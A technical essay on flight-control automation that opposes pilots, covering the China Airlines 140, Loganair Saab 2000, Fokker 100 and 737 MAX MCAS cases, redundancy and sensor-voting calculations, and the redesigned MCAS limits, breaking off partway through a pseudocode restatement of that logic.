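Airbus had already seen this kind of mistrim in service. After an incident on an A300-600 in March 1985, it designed a change that disengaged the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms of force (33 pounds). French authorities approved the change three years later. It did not apply in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing.

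Two more incidents, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, involved this exception, as the trouble in both began when the autopilot switched to go-around mode. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a second change that extended the force disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory", and China Airlines decided to make it the next time each flight control computer needed repair. None went for repair in the ten months before the accident, so the force disconnect on the aircraft that crashed did not work in go-around mode, which the aircraft was in.

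The commission concludes that the second change would have disengaged the autopilots and prevented the mistrim. This is convincing because the aircraft was still at about 1,000 feet when the first officer began pushing against the autopilots, so the 400-foot limit would not have mattered. An early disconnection would also have left the stabilizer near its normal setting.

Training might also have prevented the accident. The check sheet from the first officer's 1992 simulator course listed a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around, and the instructor had marked it complete. The commission could not establish what the demonstration involved. The captain's check sheet did not list the demonstration.

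A week after the accident, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered China Airlines to modify its aircraft promptly. French authorities made the change mandatory in August 1994 and gave operators two years to complete it. Changes to the general certification rules came later.

### Loganair's Saab 2000

Twenty years later, a different aircraft with much the same autopilot logic nearly flew into the sea off Shetland. On 15 December 2014, a Saab 2000 turboprop with 33 people on board broke off its approach to Sumburgh because of the weather. The autopilot was holding the plane at 2,000 feet when lightning struck it at 19:10:20. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) found only minor damage and no fault in the elevator controls or the autopilot.

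The commander began pulling the column, apparently by instinct. He had expected lightning to interrupt the electrical supply and disconnect the autopilot. This was reasonable on the Saab 340, an older type he had flown for 4,640 hours, compared with 143 on the Saab 2000. Both pilots later remembered hearing the autopilot disconnect, but the flight recorder shows that it stayed on.

The autopilot's target was still 2,000 feet, so as the pilots pulled the aircraft above that height, it trimmed the nose down to descend. Both pilots also pressed their trim switches, but the Saab 2000, like the unmodified A300, disabled these while the autopilot was engaged. On the Saab 340, pressing them would have disconnected the autopilot, and the commander believed the Saab 2000 worked the same way.

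The Saab's stabilizer is fixed, so its trim system moves the elevators themselves, without moving the column. If c is the distance that the pilot has pulled the column in degrees, t the nose-down trim, and k the amount of elevator that each degree of column commands, then, leaving out the small corrections that the aircraft's stability system adds, the nose-down deflection of the elevator is

t − kc

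The control system reduces k as speed increases, from 2 at low speed to 0.53 at 274 knots and above, but leaves the range of the trim unchanged. The column can move 12 degrees aft. At low speed, pulling it all the way back commands 24 degrees of nose-up elevator, far more than the trim's maximum of 10 degrees nose-down. At 274 knots it commands only about 6.4 degrees. With the nose-down trim at nearly 9 degrees, as on this flight, a full pull would still leave the elevator about

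9 − (0.53 × 12) ≈ 2.6 degrees

nose-down. The pilots could thus outpull the autopilot while the aircraft was slow, but lost this ability as it accelerated.

For about two and a half minutes the pilots pulled the column back harder and harder, and the aircraft climbed in steps to 4,000 feet. By then they were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force and the column was almost fully back, but the nose still dropped. The aircraft gained speed as it descended, which further reduced the column's effect.

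The autopilot then disengaged at 19:13:06, when a brief fault gave one of its computers invalid data from an air data computer, which measures speed and altitude. The nose was 10 degrees below the horizon. Without the fault, the autopilot would have stayed on until the nose was 17 degrees below. The pilots kept the column fully back, and their trim switches now worked. The nose went as low as 19 degrees, the speed reached 330 knots, 80 above the limit, and the rate of descent peaked at 9,500 feet per minute. At its lowest point the aircraft was at 1,100 feet, which it would have lost in about seven seconds at the peak rate of descent. It recovered and landed at Aberdeen, and nobody was hurt.

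### Alerts that did not help

Unlike the A300, the Saab alerted pilots when they overpowered the autopilot. A flashing P (for pitch) or R (for roll) appeared on the main flight display. If the pilot kept up the force for ten seconds, a mistrim caution appeared with a chime and a flashing light. All of these alerts worked during the incident.

The commander did not know what the P meant and did not remember any cautions. The co-pilot recalled letters that she thought might indicate a test of the flight controls. The display showed the letters AP whether the autopilot was on or off, in green when it was on and white when it was off. Believing that lightning had damaged the elevator controls, the commander called for the emergency trim, which did nothing because the controls had not failed. He later disconnected the two control columns from each other. Both actions made sense for a damaged aircraft,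 but neither switched off the autopilot.

The AAIB calculates that an autopilot designed to disengage at a column force of 25 pounds would have done so about 20 seconds after the lightning, at 2,200 feet. Blocking the opposing trim would also have let the commander keep control, though he would have had to pull 25 pounds harder than normal.

Saab told AAIB that, with a crew this disoriented, disconnecting the autopilot could have made the outcome worse. It also said that letting the trim switches disconnect the autopilot would cause more accidental disconnections. The concern about accidental disconnections is reasonable, but the recorded flight gives little support to the other objection, because the autopilot's trim put the aircraft into the dive and the aircraft recovered only after the autopilot disengaged. Neither Saab nor the autopilot's manufacturer could produce documents explaining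 why the trim switches did not disconnect it, and each said the other had made the decision.

### Other aircraft with the same logic

Three features together made the A300 and the Saab 2000 dangerous. A pilot could overpower the autopilot without disengaging it, the autopilot could trim against the pilot, and the trim switches had no effect. The AAIB looked at 22 airliner types and found that only the Saab 2000 still had all three.

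The Fokker 100 also used to have an autopilot that could stay engaged and trim against a pilot pushing on the control column. In November 2000, one of these aircraft was flying to Paris when its elevator jammed, probably because of ice. The crew broke it partly free and at some point engaged the autopilot, though neither pilot remembered doing so. When the ice cleared, they were still pushing hard on the column while the autopilot trimmed the nose up. They moved passengers to the front of the cabin to help bring the nose down. The problem ended when the commander turned the manual trim wheel, which disengaged the autopilot.

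By July 2006, Dutch authorities had counted at least ten events in which crews overpowered the autopilot on Fokker 70s and 100s. They ordered a modification that disengaged the autopilot if a pilot held a trim switch for more than 1.5 seconds. Fokker told the AAIB in April 2015 that it had received no further reports of such events. The lack of reports is encouraging, but crews may not have recognized or reported every event.

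Disconnecting automation through the trim switches works only if the pilot uses them. In 2007 a Boeing 737-300 approached Bournemouth with its thrust at idle after the automatic throttle had disconnected without the crew noticing. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot trimmed the nose up to hold the glide path. When the crew applied full thrust, the nose rose to 44 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The pilots held the column fully forward, but 50 seconds passed before either used the trim switches. They recovered and landed normally. The crew had not been overriding the autopilot, but it left them with the same kind of mistrim as at Nagoya.

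### Changes after the Saab incident

Loganair acted first. According to the AAIB, the airline briefed its Saab 2000 pilots within days and told them to make sure the autopilot was off whenever the controls felt unusually heavy. It also added the situation to their simulator training and required the pilot flying to press the disconnect button even when the autopilot seemed to have disconnected by itself.

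AAIB wanted the aircraft changed as well. SHK (2016), the Swedish accident investigation authority, objected that only a serious enough risk can justify a measure as drastic as modifying a whole fleet of certified aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially took a similar view, replying in February 2017 that simple improvements deserved further study but that a force disconnect would be out of proportion, according to AAIB's record of the official responses, *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2024). In 2018, however, EASA issued an airworthiness directive, a mandatory safety order, for the Saab 2000.

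EASA also reviewed the autopilots of other large aircraft it had certified. It found no other European Union design that needed a change, but the review had initially included British types, such as the BAe 146, a four-engined regional jet. In February 2022, more than five years after AAIB's recommendation, the UK Civil Aviation Authority ordered a change to that aircraft so that pressing either pilot's electric trim switch would disconnect the autopilot. The BAe 146 was not among AAIB's 22 types, so the survey had understated how many aircraft needed attention.

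### Comparison with MCAS

On the 737 MAX, the pilots' trim inputs allowed MCAS to act again. On the Airbus and the Saab, the pilots' force on the column moved the aircraft away from the autopilot's target, so the autopilot kept trimming. If they had let go in the first few seconds, the Airbus would probably have climbed away from the runway and the Saab would have returned to 2,000 feet. Letting go later would have been dangerous, because only the pilots' force was countering the trim.

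| Event | Pattern | What the crew could see | What stopped the automation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS accidents, 2018 and 2019 | Repeated nose-down trim on false data | Moving trim wheel and heavy column, but no MCAS indicator | Cutout switches; the trim switches stopped it only temporarily | Boeing had to correct the repeated commands and the unlimited total movement |
| China Airlines 140, 1994 | Hidden opposition through the stabilizer | GO AROUND on the mode display; trim wheels out of normal view | First officer disengaged the autopilots, but the mistrim remained | Column force now disengages the autopilot in go-around mode |
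| Fokker 100 near Paris, 2000 | Hidden opposition through the stabilizer | Heavy column, which the crew attributed to a jam | Commander turned the manual trim wheel | Holding a trim switch now disengages the autopilot |
| Loganair Saab 2000, 2014 | Hidden opposition through elevator trim | P and R symbols, mistrim cautions and the colour of the letters AP | Brief fault in air data | Loganair revised its training; EASA issued a directive for the type |

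## When is switching the automation off the safe response to a fault?

Switching a function off is safe if the vehicle can do without it until the journey ends or the operator has taken over. MCAS meets this condition. Without it, a 737 MAX would have handled less well near a stall, whereas its false commands led to the loss of two aircraft. Switching off an automatic landing system 30 feet above a foggy runway is unsafe because the pilots cannot see well enough to land by eye.

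### Fail-safe, fail-passive, fail-operational and fail-degraded

In everyday engineering, a fail-safe machine stops in a harmless state when it breaks. On a train with air brakes, a loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes, so a burst pipe stops the train.

An aircraft in flight has no harmless stopped state, and in aviation "fail-safe" refers to a whole approach to design. The FAA tells manufacturers to rule out catastrophic single failures and to consider what happens if something else then fails on the same flight. It lists eleven design techniques, including backup systems, physical separation, failure warnings, crew procedures and limits on the effect of a failure, and advises that one technique alone is seldom enough. A fail-safe design can therefore include functions that shut down after a fault and functions that carry on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing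 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel's review of the aircraft's certification, ranks the techniques. Designers should first remove or reduce a hazard through the design itself, and rely on the pilots as little as possible.

The other terms describe what a particular function does after a failure. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) calls a landing system fail-passive if a failure causes no significant deviation in flight path or attitude. The aircraft may lose the function, and the pilots may have to abandon the landing. A fail-operational system can still complete the approach and touchdown after losing any single component.

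The term "fail-degraded", more common in the car industry, describes a function that keeps working after a fault, but less well, such as power steering that gives the driver less help. Similarly, certain failures make the computers in fly-by-wire airliners revert to simpler control laws that lack some envelope protections.

Disengaging a function does not by itself make it fail-passive. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, cutting the trim power stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer 2.3 units out of place, and the A300 at Nagoya was still badly out of trim after the first officer disengaged the autopilots. An older European rule, in EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2*, required that pilots could disengage an automatic landing system at any time without meeting out-of-trim forces large enough to upset the flight path. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires a fail-passive landing system to detect and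 neutralize any fault that is not extremely remote before it significantly affects the trim, flight path or attitude.

### Automatic landing in fog

An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a three-degree slope descends about 12 feet each second. At a height of 200 feet it is about 16 seconds from touchdown. At 50 feet it has about four seconds left, or slightly more because raising the nose just before touchdown slows the descent.

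With a fail-passive system, the pilots have a decision height, typically no lower than 50 feet. By then they must see enough to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right place. The lowest permitted visibility at the touchdown zone is 600 feet, which the aircraft covers in two and a half seconds. The FAA notes that this is enough for pilots to check their position, but not to land by eye without guidance. If the system disconnects in the last four seconds, they must normally go around, though they may continue if they judge it safer.

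A fail-passive system is acceptable for automatic landing only because the pilots can still go around. EASA allows the aircraft to lose automatic landing below the decision height up to once in 1,000 approaches, but the manufacturer must show that pilots can go around by hand from any point down to touchdown without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Showing this typically takes about ten go-arounds in flight tests, with simulator tests where necessary.

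Fail-operational landings generally use an alert height instead, set at 200 feet or lower. The crew abandons the approach if a redundant part fails above this height. Below it, the system can finish the landing despite the failure, and the pilots do not need to see the runway. EASA requires the total loss of such a system below the alert height to be extremely remote, or about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The FAA applies the figure per flight instead of per hour when a failure matters in only one phase of flight. On that reading, the limit is one loss in ten million landings, 10,000 times stricter than the limit for a fail-passive system.

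The short exposure makes such a figure achievable. A component that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a one in two million chance of failing in the last 16 seconds.

The permitted visibility also depends on the rollout system, which guides the aircraft along the runway after touchdown. The FAA gives these minimums, in feet:

| Landing system | Rollout system | Touchdown zone | Middle of runway | Rollout end |
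|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either type | None | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Fail-passive | Either type | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Pilots need to see 600 feet ahead to steer by eye at high speed, but 400 feet is enough to check the rollout guidance and take over if it fails. If both systems are fail-operational, pilots don't need to see the runway to land. The 300 feet of visibility still required is for taxiing.

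A fail-operational system can consist of two fail-passive autopilots, each with two channels that check each other. When the channels in one autopilot disagree, that autopilot disconnects and the other lands the aircraft. Another arrangement uses three autopilots, so two can still check each other after one fails. EASA requires the system to behave as fail-passive once a first failure has removed its fail-operational capability.

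### Comparing the harm of losing a function with the harm of a false activation

The FAA's definition of a failure covers both the loss of a function and its malfunction. For automation that moves a control, the most dangerous malfunction is usually erroneous activation. Making the function shut down more readily reduces erroneous activations but causes the function to be lost more often, so the choice depends on whether erroneous activation or loss of the function does more harm.

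Suppose a warning sign appears, such as two sensors that disagree. Let q be the probability that the function will act erroneously if it stays on, E the harm this would do, and L the expected harm of having no function for the rest of the journey. Leaving the function on has an expected cost of qE. Switching it off costs L, whether or not it was faulty. Switching it off is therefore better when

q > L/E

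L is the probability that the vehicle will need the function before the journey ends, multiplied by the harm of not having it. If L is small, even a slight suspicion of a fault justifies switching the automation off.

A function that improves comfort or control feel has a very small L. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent review of the corrected MCAS for the FAA, describes the function's purpose as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Losing it for one flight does little harm. E depends on the function's authority, which changed during MCAS's development. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing first designed the software for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to reduce the pitch-up tendency at low speed. MCAS went from relatively benign to much more aggressive, but Boeing did not consistently update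 the safety assessments. The larger movements greatly increased E, so a lower level of suspicion should have been enough to shut the function down.

Stall prevention is harder to judge because L can vary greatly within one flight. If the chance of needing the function before landing is one in 10,000, and its absence would then do as much harm as a false activation, a shutdown is better whenever q exceeds one in 10,000. But if the sensors disagree when the aircraft is close to a stall, the chance of needing the function is far higher. Ice makes this combination more likely because it can jam the sensors and reduce the angle at which the wing stalls. The FAA warns applicants not to multiply the probability of a system failure by that of an operating condition unless the two are independent or the calculation accounts for the link between them.

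Whether the function can safely shut down also depends on how the aircraft behaves in a stall. If pilots can recover by ordinary means, the function can shut down and leave them to watch the speed. If the aircraft may not recover, a single sensor fault followed by a stall could be catastrophic. The FAA generally does not accept a design in which one failure combined with an operating condition can cause a catastrophe, although it makes exceptions. An aircraft that may not recover needs stall prevention that keeps working after the first fault, or some other protection.

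Designers of fighters such as the F-16 deliberately reduce the aircraft's natural stability to make it more agile. In an unstable aircraft, a small disturbance in pitch grows instead of dying away. If the disturbance starts at θ₀ and doubles every T seconds, after t seconds it has grown to

θ₀ × 2^(t/T)

If T is half a second, an illustrative value for a strongly unstable aircraft, one degree grows to 16 degrees in two seconds. A pilot cannot reliably correct this by hand, so losing the computers is about as bad as a false command from them, and L/E is close to one. Switching off the whole function is therefore almost never the better choice, and the system has to identify the faulty channel and exclude only that one. The F-16 has four channels, so if one is excluded and a second fails, the other two can still outvote it.

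In a steer-by-wire car, electric motors turn the front wheels in response to a sensor on the steering wheel. Some designs keep a mechanical shaft that a clutch can reconnect, and these can switch the electronics off. Without a shaft, the driver of a moving car has no other way to steer. Suppose such a car is taking a bend of radius R at speed v, with a gap d between its side and the edge of the lane. If a fault leaves the wheels pointing straight ahead, the car leaves the lane after about

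t = √(2Rd) ÷ v

On a bend with a 500-metre radius, with a gap of 0.8 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car would leave its lane 0.94 seconds after the steering switched off. A false steering command could take it out of its lane just as fast, so both L and E are large. Two motors with separate power supplies would let the car keep steering after one fails, perhaps with less force. The car could then slow down and signal the driver to stop. Once it is parked, L is zero and the steering can safely switch off.

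### What one, two or three sensors can reveal

A system that relies on a single sensor can detect an error only when the reading is implausible. A range check could have rejected the 74.5 degrees that the left vane showed on Ethiopian Airlines 302, since no airliner flies at that angle. The vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, and many of its readings could have passed the same check.

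Comparing two sensors can reveal an error even when each reading looks plausible, but the readings alone do not show which one is wrong. The cautious response is to switch the function off, as the corrected MCAS does. The designer also has to decide how much disagreement to allow, because healthy vanes on opposite sides of an aircraft often give slightly different readings. Tightening the threshold catches smaller errors but causes more needless shutdowns. EASA notes that manufacturers of landing systems may have to measure the monitored values in flight to find out how often they would reach the warning threshold.

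With three sensors, the computer can use the middle reading. If they show 5, 6 and 26 degrees, the middle reading is 6 and the faulty vane has almost no effect. The average would be over 12 degrees.

The benefit can be calculated for a function that moves the nose down at a high angle of attack. The calculation assumes that each sensor develops a plausible error once in 100,000 hours on average (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour), that errors occur independently, and that all the sensors work at the start of a one-hour flight. An error can produce a false high reading, which activates the function, or a false low one, which prevents it from acting. The calculation pessimistically applies the full rate to each.

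With one sensor, erroneous activation and loss of function each have a rate of λ. If the function requires two sensors to agree, erroneous activation requires both to fail, which has a probability of λ². But an error in either sensor shuts the function down, so the rate of lost function is 2λ. Three sensors form three pairs, and errors in any pair can make the vote wrong, which gives 3λ² for each outcome.

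| Arrangement | Erroneous activation per flight hour | Worst class within the limit | Lost function per flight hour | Worst class within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10⁻⁵ | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Major |
| Two that must agree | 10⁻¹⁰ | Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Major, narrowly |
| Two out of three | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Catastrophic | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Catastrophic |

The two-sensor arrangement stays within the major class for lost function only because the FAA accepts up to twice the nominal limit for that class. It suits a function such as MCAS, whose erroneous activation can be catastrophic but whose loss is tolerable. A single sensor is unacceptable for such a function because 10⁻⁵ is 10,000 times the catastrophic limit and the FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. The fighter and the steer-by-wire car need at least the protection of the bottom row because losing the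 function can itself be catastrophic.

Longer flights give a second error more time to occur. For a flight of T hours, the probability that both sensors fail is (λT)². Dividing by T gives an hourly average of λ²T. On a five-hour flight, this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for two sensors and three times that, 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, for three. The larger figure still passes because the FAA accepts values within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹.

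An unnoticed sensor error is much more serious. Suppose the function acts only when both sensors read high, but nothing compares their readings or warns the crew. One vane could then stick at a high value for many flights without effect, because the function would not act unless the other also read high. If mechanics checked the vanes every 500 hours, the average rate of erroneous activation would be 500λ², or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 50 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

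For hidden faults like this, one method the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time below 1/1,000. These sensors would then need a check every 100 hours. The average rate of erroneous activation would still be 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit, so this design would need something better than the check. The FAA also prefers continuous monitoring to maintenance checks wherever practical. A comparison on every flight brings the exposure time back to the length of one flight.

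### When the sensors fail together

The calculation assumed that sensor errors are independent. But real sensors share weather, power supplies, manufacturers and mechanics, so one event can disable or corrupt several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure.

Engineers often represent this with a factor β, the share of sensor errors that affect all the sensors together. The rate of erroneous activation with two sensors becomes roughly

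λ² + βλ

With an assumed β of 1 per cent, the first term is 10⁻¹⁰ and the second is 10⁻⁷. The total is about 1,000 times the figure in the table and 100 times the catastrophic limit. Adding a third sensor of the same kind hardly changes the total, because the common event affects that sensor too. To bring the second term down to 10⁻⁹, no more than one error in 10,000 could be common to all the sensors. This is hard to prove from service records because the events are so rare.

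A common cause can make automation act wrongly without affecting every sensor. On Lufthansa flight 1829 in 2014, two of the Airbus A321's three angle-of-attack vanes froze at similar values, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third and lowered the nose.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. If the same icy weather could freeze two vanes, the loss of both may therefore count as a single failure, and the rule against catastrophic single failures would apply to the pair. The agency's examples of common causes include fluid contamination, loss of a shared power supply, maintenance errors and the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems, as the faulty vane did on the MAX accident flights.

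Using a different method of measurement helps more than adding another identical sensor. In steady flight, for instance, a computer can estimate the angle of attack without a vane, since lift has to match the aircraft's weight W times the load factor n:

nW = ½ρV²S × C_L(α)

Here ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L(α) the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack α until the wing nears a stall. The computer can work out α from the other values. On the 737 MAX, the designer would have to use airspeed without its angle-of-attack correction, because otherwise some of a vane's error would carry over into the estimate.

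Comparing sensor readings does not catch faults that arise after the comparison. Simulator tests during certification of the corrected MCAS revealed a potential problem with processor and memory failures in the flight control computer. Such failures could corrupt the stabilizer command after the vane readings had been compared. According to the FAA Technical Advisory Board, Boeing added new monitors to detect them.

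An error in the requirements defeats voting completely. Three computers with the same faulty specification will agree on the same wrong command.

A protective shutdown can also be a common cause. The FAA's list includes overheating protection that disconnects several components at once. For fail-operational landing systems, EASA requires special precautions to keep redundant parts from disengaging simultaneously. Without them, a rule meant to shut down one faulty autopilot could also shut down the healthy ones a few seconds before touchdown.

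### When shutting down creates work for the operator

Over 100 million flight hours, the single-sensor design in the example would cause about 1,000 erroneous activations. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent almost all of them if common-cause failures were negligible, but crews would face about 2,000 shutdowns. For a function like MCAS, this is a good trade if crews can cope with nearly all of the shutdowns.

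The probability of a sensor error does not measure whether the pilots can take over. The FAA allows a manufacturer to count on a crew's response if it requires no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardize other safety tasks, but considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of crew errors. The lost-function figure in the table therefore covers only events up to the moment the pilots take over, and the rest of the argument has to rely on specialists' judgement and simulator or flight tests.

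A fault is also likely to give the crew other work at the same time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questions whether certification adequately accounts for multiple alarms and startled pilots when one failure sets off others. Even a harmless shutdown adds another alert for the crew to interpret. Misleading information can also lead a crew to switch off something that works. For landings that combine an autopilot with a head-up display, EASA requires that a faulty display not lead the pilot to disengage a working autopilot and follow the display.

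Designers can sometimes choose when a shutdown happens. With enough redundancy, the system can isolate the faulty part at once and keep the function running until the operator has time to take over. A fail-operational landing system that loses one channel at 100 feet can complete the landing, and the airline can repair it before the next flight in fog.

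## How can the automation's total effect be limited?

The original MCAS limited the size of each command but not their sum, so repeated commands could drive the stabilizer to its stop. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated unintended activation while developing the aircraft and, according to the FAA Technical Advisory Board, "deemed it no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". They assumed that pilots would trim away the whole error after every command. When the board's pilots tried the condition, they needed considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switch to control the pitch.

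A designer can limit the size and rate of each action, the total of all actions in one event, the position the control may reach, and the conditions for acting again. The redesigned MCAS uses all four, because each limit alone would leave some cases uncovered.

### Four kinds of limit

A limit on size and rate prevents a single large or violent movement. If automation moves a control at r degrees per second and the operator responds after T seconds, the control will have moved by rT or by the full step, whichever is smaller. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed a malfunction would move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 units, which pilots could counter with the column alone. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, such a command lasts 2.2 seconds and ends before many pilots would react. A 2.5-degree command lasts more than nine seconds,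 so its effect depends heavily on how soon the pilot interrupts it.

The right rate also depends on the aircraft's speed. A given stabilizer movement produces force in proportion to the dynamic pressure, ½ρV², so one degree produces about 2.7 times as much force at 360 knots as at 220. MCAS commanded smaller movements at high Mach numbers but always trimmed at the same rate. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, an aviation engineering column, criticizes Boeing for keeping the fast rate at high speed. It suggests that the resulting jolts threw the pilots off their seats and delayed their response. That is a guess from the recorded accelerations, but the point about speed is sound. Mach number alone doesn't determine the force either, because at the same Mach number the dynamic pressure is about 3.5 times as high at 5,000 feet as at 35,000.

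A cumulative limit caps the sum of the automation's movements during one event, such as a period of high angle of attack. The designer has to decide whether to subtract the operator's corrections from this sum. On Lion Air 610, MCAS and the pilots each moved the stabilizer a total of about 25 degrees, in opposite directions, and it stayed close to a normal setting for most of that time. A limit on net movement would not have stopped MCAS during that period, because each correction by the captain would have allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again. A limit of 2.5 degrees on MCAS's own movements, without subtracting the pilots' corrections, would have stopped it after the equivalent of one full command.

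An absolute position limit keeps the control within a range that the operator can counter. Cancelling a stabilizer error of Δi takes (a₁/a₂)Δi of elevator, where a₁ and a₂ are the forces that the stabilizer and elevator produce per degree. If the elevator can reach δ_max and the pilot needs δ_m of that for manoeuvring, the error must satisfy

Δi ≤ (a₂/a₁)(δ_max − δ_m)

For illustration, if a₁/a₂ = 2 and 5 of the 15 available degrees of elevator are reserved for manoeuvring, the elevator could offset a stabilizer error of up to 5 degrees. The elevator's actuators may not reach full deflection at high speed, so the designer has to reduce the limit as speed increases or set it for the worst case.

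The re-arming condition should depend on the vehicle's state. The operator's opposing input should never satisfy it, because the operator may have noticed a fault. If a high angle of attack triggered the function, a return to a low angle is the natural condition for re-arming it.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Size and rate of each action | A large or violent single movement | Many small movements that add up |
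| Cumulative total per event | Repeated movements within one event | A series of separate events |
| Absolute position | A mistrim too large for the operator to counter | An endless struggle within the permitted range |
| Re-arming on the vehicle's state | New actions triggered by the operator's corrections | New actions triggered by an oscillating sensor |

### How the redesigned MCAS reads its sensors

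The new software compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. The older Speed Trim function, which moves the stabilizer to keep the aircraft's speed stable in manual flight, also switches off for the rest of the flight. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

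When the vanes agree closely enough, the computer takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the previous result was 5 degrees and the vanes now read 5 and 9, the result stays at 5. The result rises only when both vanes read higher than the previous result, and falls only when both read lower, so a single vane that oscillates around the correct value has little effect. The method also protects the aircraft while the computer is still timing how long the vanes have disagreed. If one vane jumps to 74.5 degrees while the other reads 15, the result cannot rise above 15.

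The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which made the redesign mandatory, responds to some commenters' concerns that the middle-value calculation could diverge or cause an oscillation. The result cannot diverge while the sensor readings stay bounded, because it always lies between the two current readings. An oscillation involving the aircraft's response is harder to rule out by analysis alone, because the aircraft's movement changes both readings. The FAA reports that tests with an oscillating sensor, and with sensors up to 5.5 degrees apart, showed the design was safe.

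If the computer detects an electrical failure in a vane's sensor circuit, however, it stops using that vane and continues to run MCAS on the other, without comparing readings or taking a middle value. If a bird then struck the remaining vane, MCAS could again act on one false reading. The British Airline Pilots Association and Turkey's aviation authority were among the commenters who objected to MCAS remaining available after certain sensor failures. The FAA considers both failures in one flight extremely improbable, and says that pilots could counter the resulting single command with the column or the trim switches.

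That reply is reasonable if the two failures are independent. At the illustrative failure rate used earlier, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of this sequence in a one-hour flight is about 10⁻¹⁰. But the benefit of continuing on one sensor is also small, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The limits on the command make continuing on one sensor acceptable because they reduce the harm of an erroneous activation.

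### One command for each high-angle event

MCAS now activates only if the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it while the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up. A reading that is already high when the flaps come up does not activate it. Once active, MCAS can move the stabilizer nose-down by no more than one full command.

Pressing the trim switch pauses the command. MCAS may resume after the pilot releases the switch, but only up to what remains of the original total. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 5.0 units and the full command is 2.5 degrees:

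- MCAS moves the stabilizer down by 1.0, to 4.0.
- The pilot trims it up by 0.6, to 4.6.
- MCAS may move it down by another 1.5, to 3.1, and then has nothing left.
- When the angle of attack falls, MCAS moves it back up by 1.5, to the pilot's setting of 4.6.

In the last step, MCAS reverses only the trim it has applied since the pilot last used the trim switch, so it does not undo the pilot's choice. If the pilot interrupts this reversal by pushing the column forward, MCAS completes it later. The FAA Technical Advisory Board says the limit on MCAS's command also accounts for the pilot's manual trim, so that the two cannot compound each other.

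MCAS resets only after the angle of attack falls sufficiently below the threshold. The trim switch no longer affects the reset, so Boeing removed the five-second wait.

### The maximum command limit

The software also records where the stabilizer was when MCAS first activated. If the stabilizer later moves a set distance from that position, MCAS and Speed Trim switch off for the rest of the flight. Boeing set this distance so that the pilots can still hold level flight and manoeuvre with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches.

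A permanent reference would become misleading, because the correct stabilizer position changes as the aircraft burns fuel and changes speed. The computer therefore updates the reference after one unbroken minute on autopilot, or five unbroken minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold, because by then the aircraft has probably been in trim for a while. If a faulty sensor's reading crosses the threshold every minute or two in manual flight, there are never five unbroken minutes, and the reference stays the same.

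### Monitoring between the two computers

The limits described so far depend on a flight control computer that works correctly. Boeing reclassified the processor and memory faults found in the simulator tests as catastrophic and added a monitor. Each computer now checks both computers' trim commands against its own calculation. If the commands and the calculation differ for a total of one second, the computer that detected the difference takes over and blocks the other's trim commands. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer moves only about 0.27 degrees in that second.

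Both computers use the same sensor data for this check so that small differences between inputs do not cause false alarms. The monitor can therefore detect a wrong calculation but not a wrong sensor reading, which the vane comparison is meant to detect. The monitor does not run during automatic landings that use two autopilot channels.

The time count goes up while the computers disagree and down while they agree. If it fell as fast as it rose, a fault that drove the trim for 0.4 seconds in every second would never bring the count to the one-second limit, even though the trim movements could add up. A designer can prevent this by making the count fall more slowly than it rises, although that also causes more false alarms.

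Software cannot limit a movement that it does not control. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes a risk that damage to one wire bundle could make the stabilizer run away without a command from the computers. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

### The logic as pseudocode

The following pseudocode restates the FAA's description of the new MCAS. It leaves out the monitor between the computers and the adjustment for a pilot's nose-down trim, and it uses the same condition for returning the stabilizer and for resetting. According to one passage in the FAA's review, MCAS can resume after pilot trim only if the angle is still increasing. The pseudocode omits this requirement, so it is slightly more permissive.

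```
At take-off: off = no, reference = none
On entering manual flight with flaps up: armed = no, active = no

Many times a second in manual flight with flaps up, while off = no:

1. If both sensors are valid:
       if they differ by more than 5.5° for the set time:
           off = yes, stop
       angle = middle of (left, right, previous angle)
   If only one is valid:
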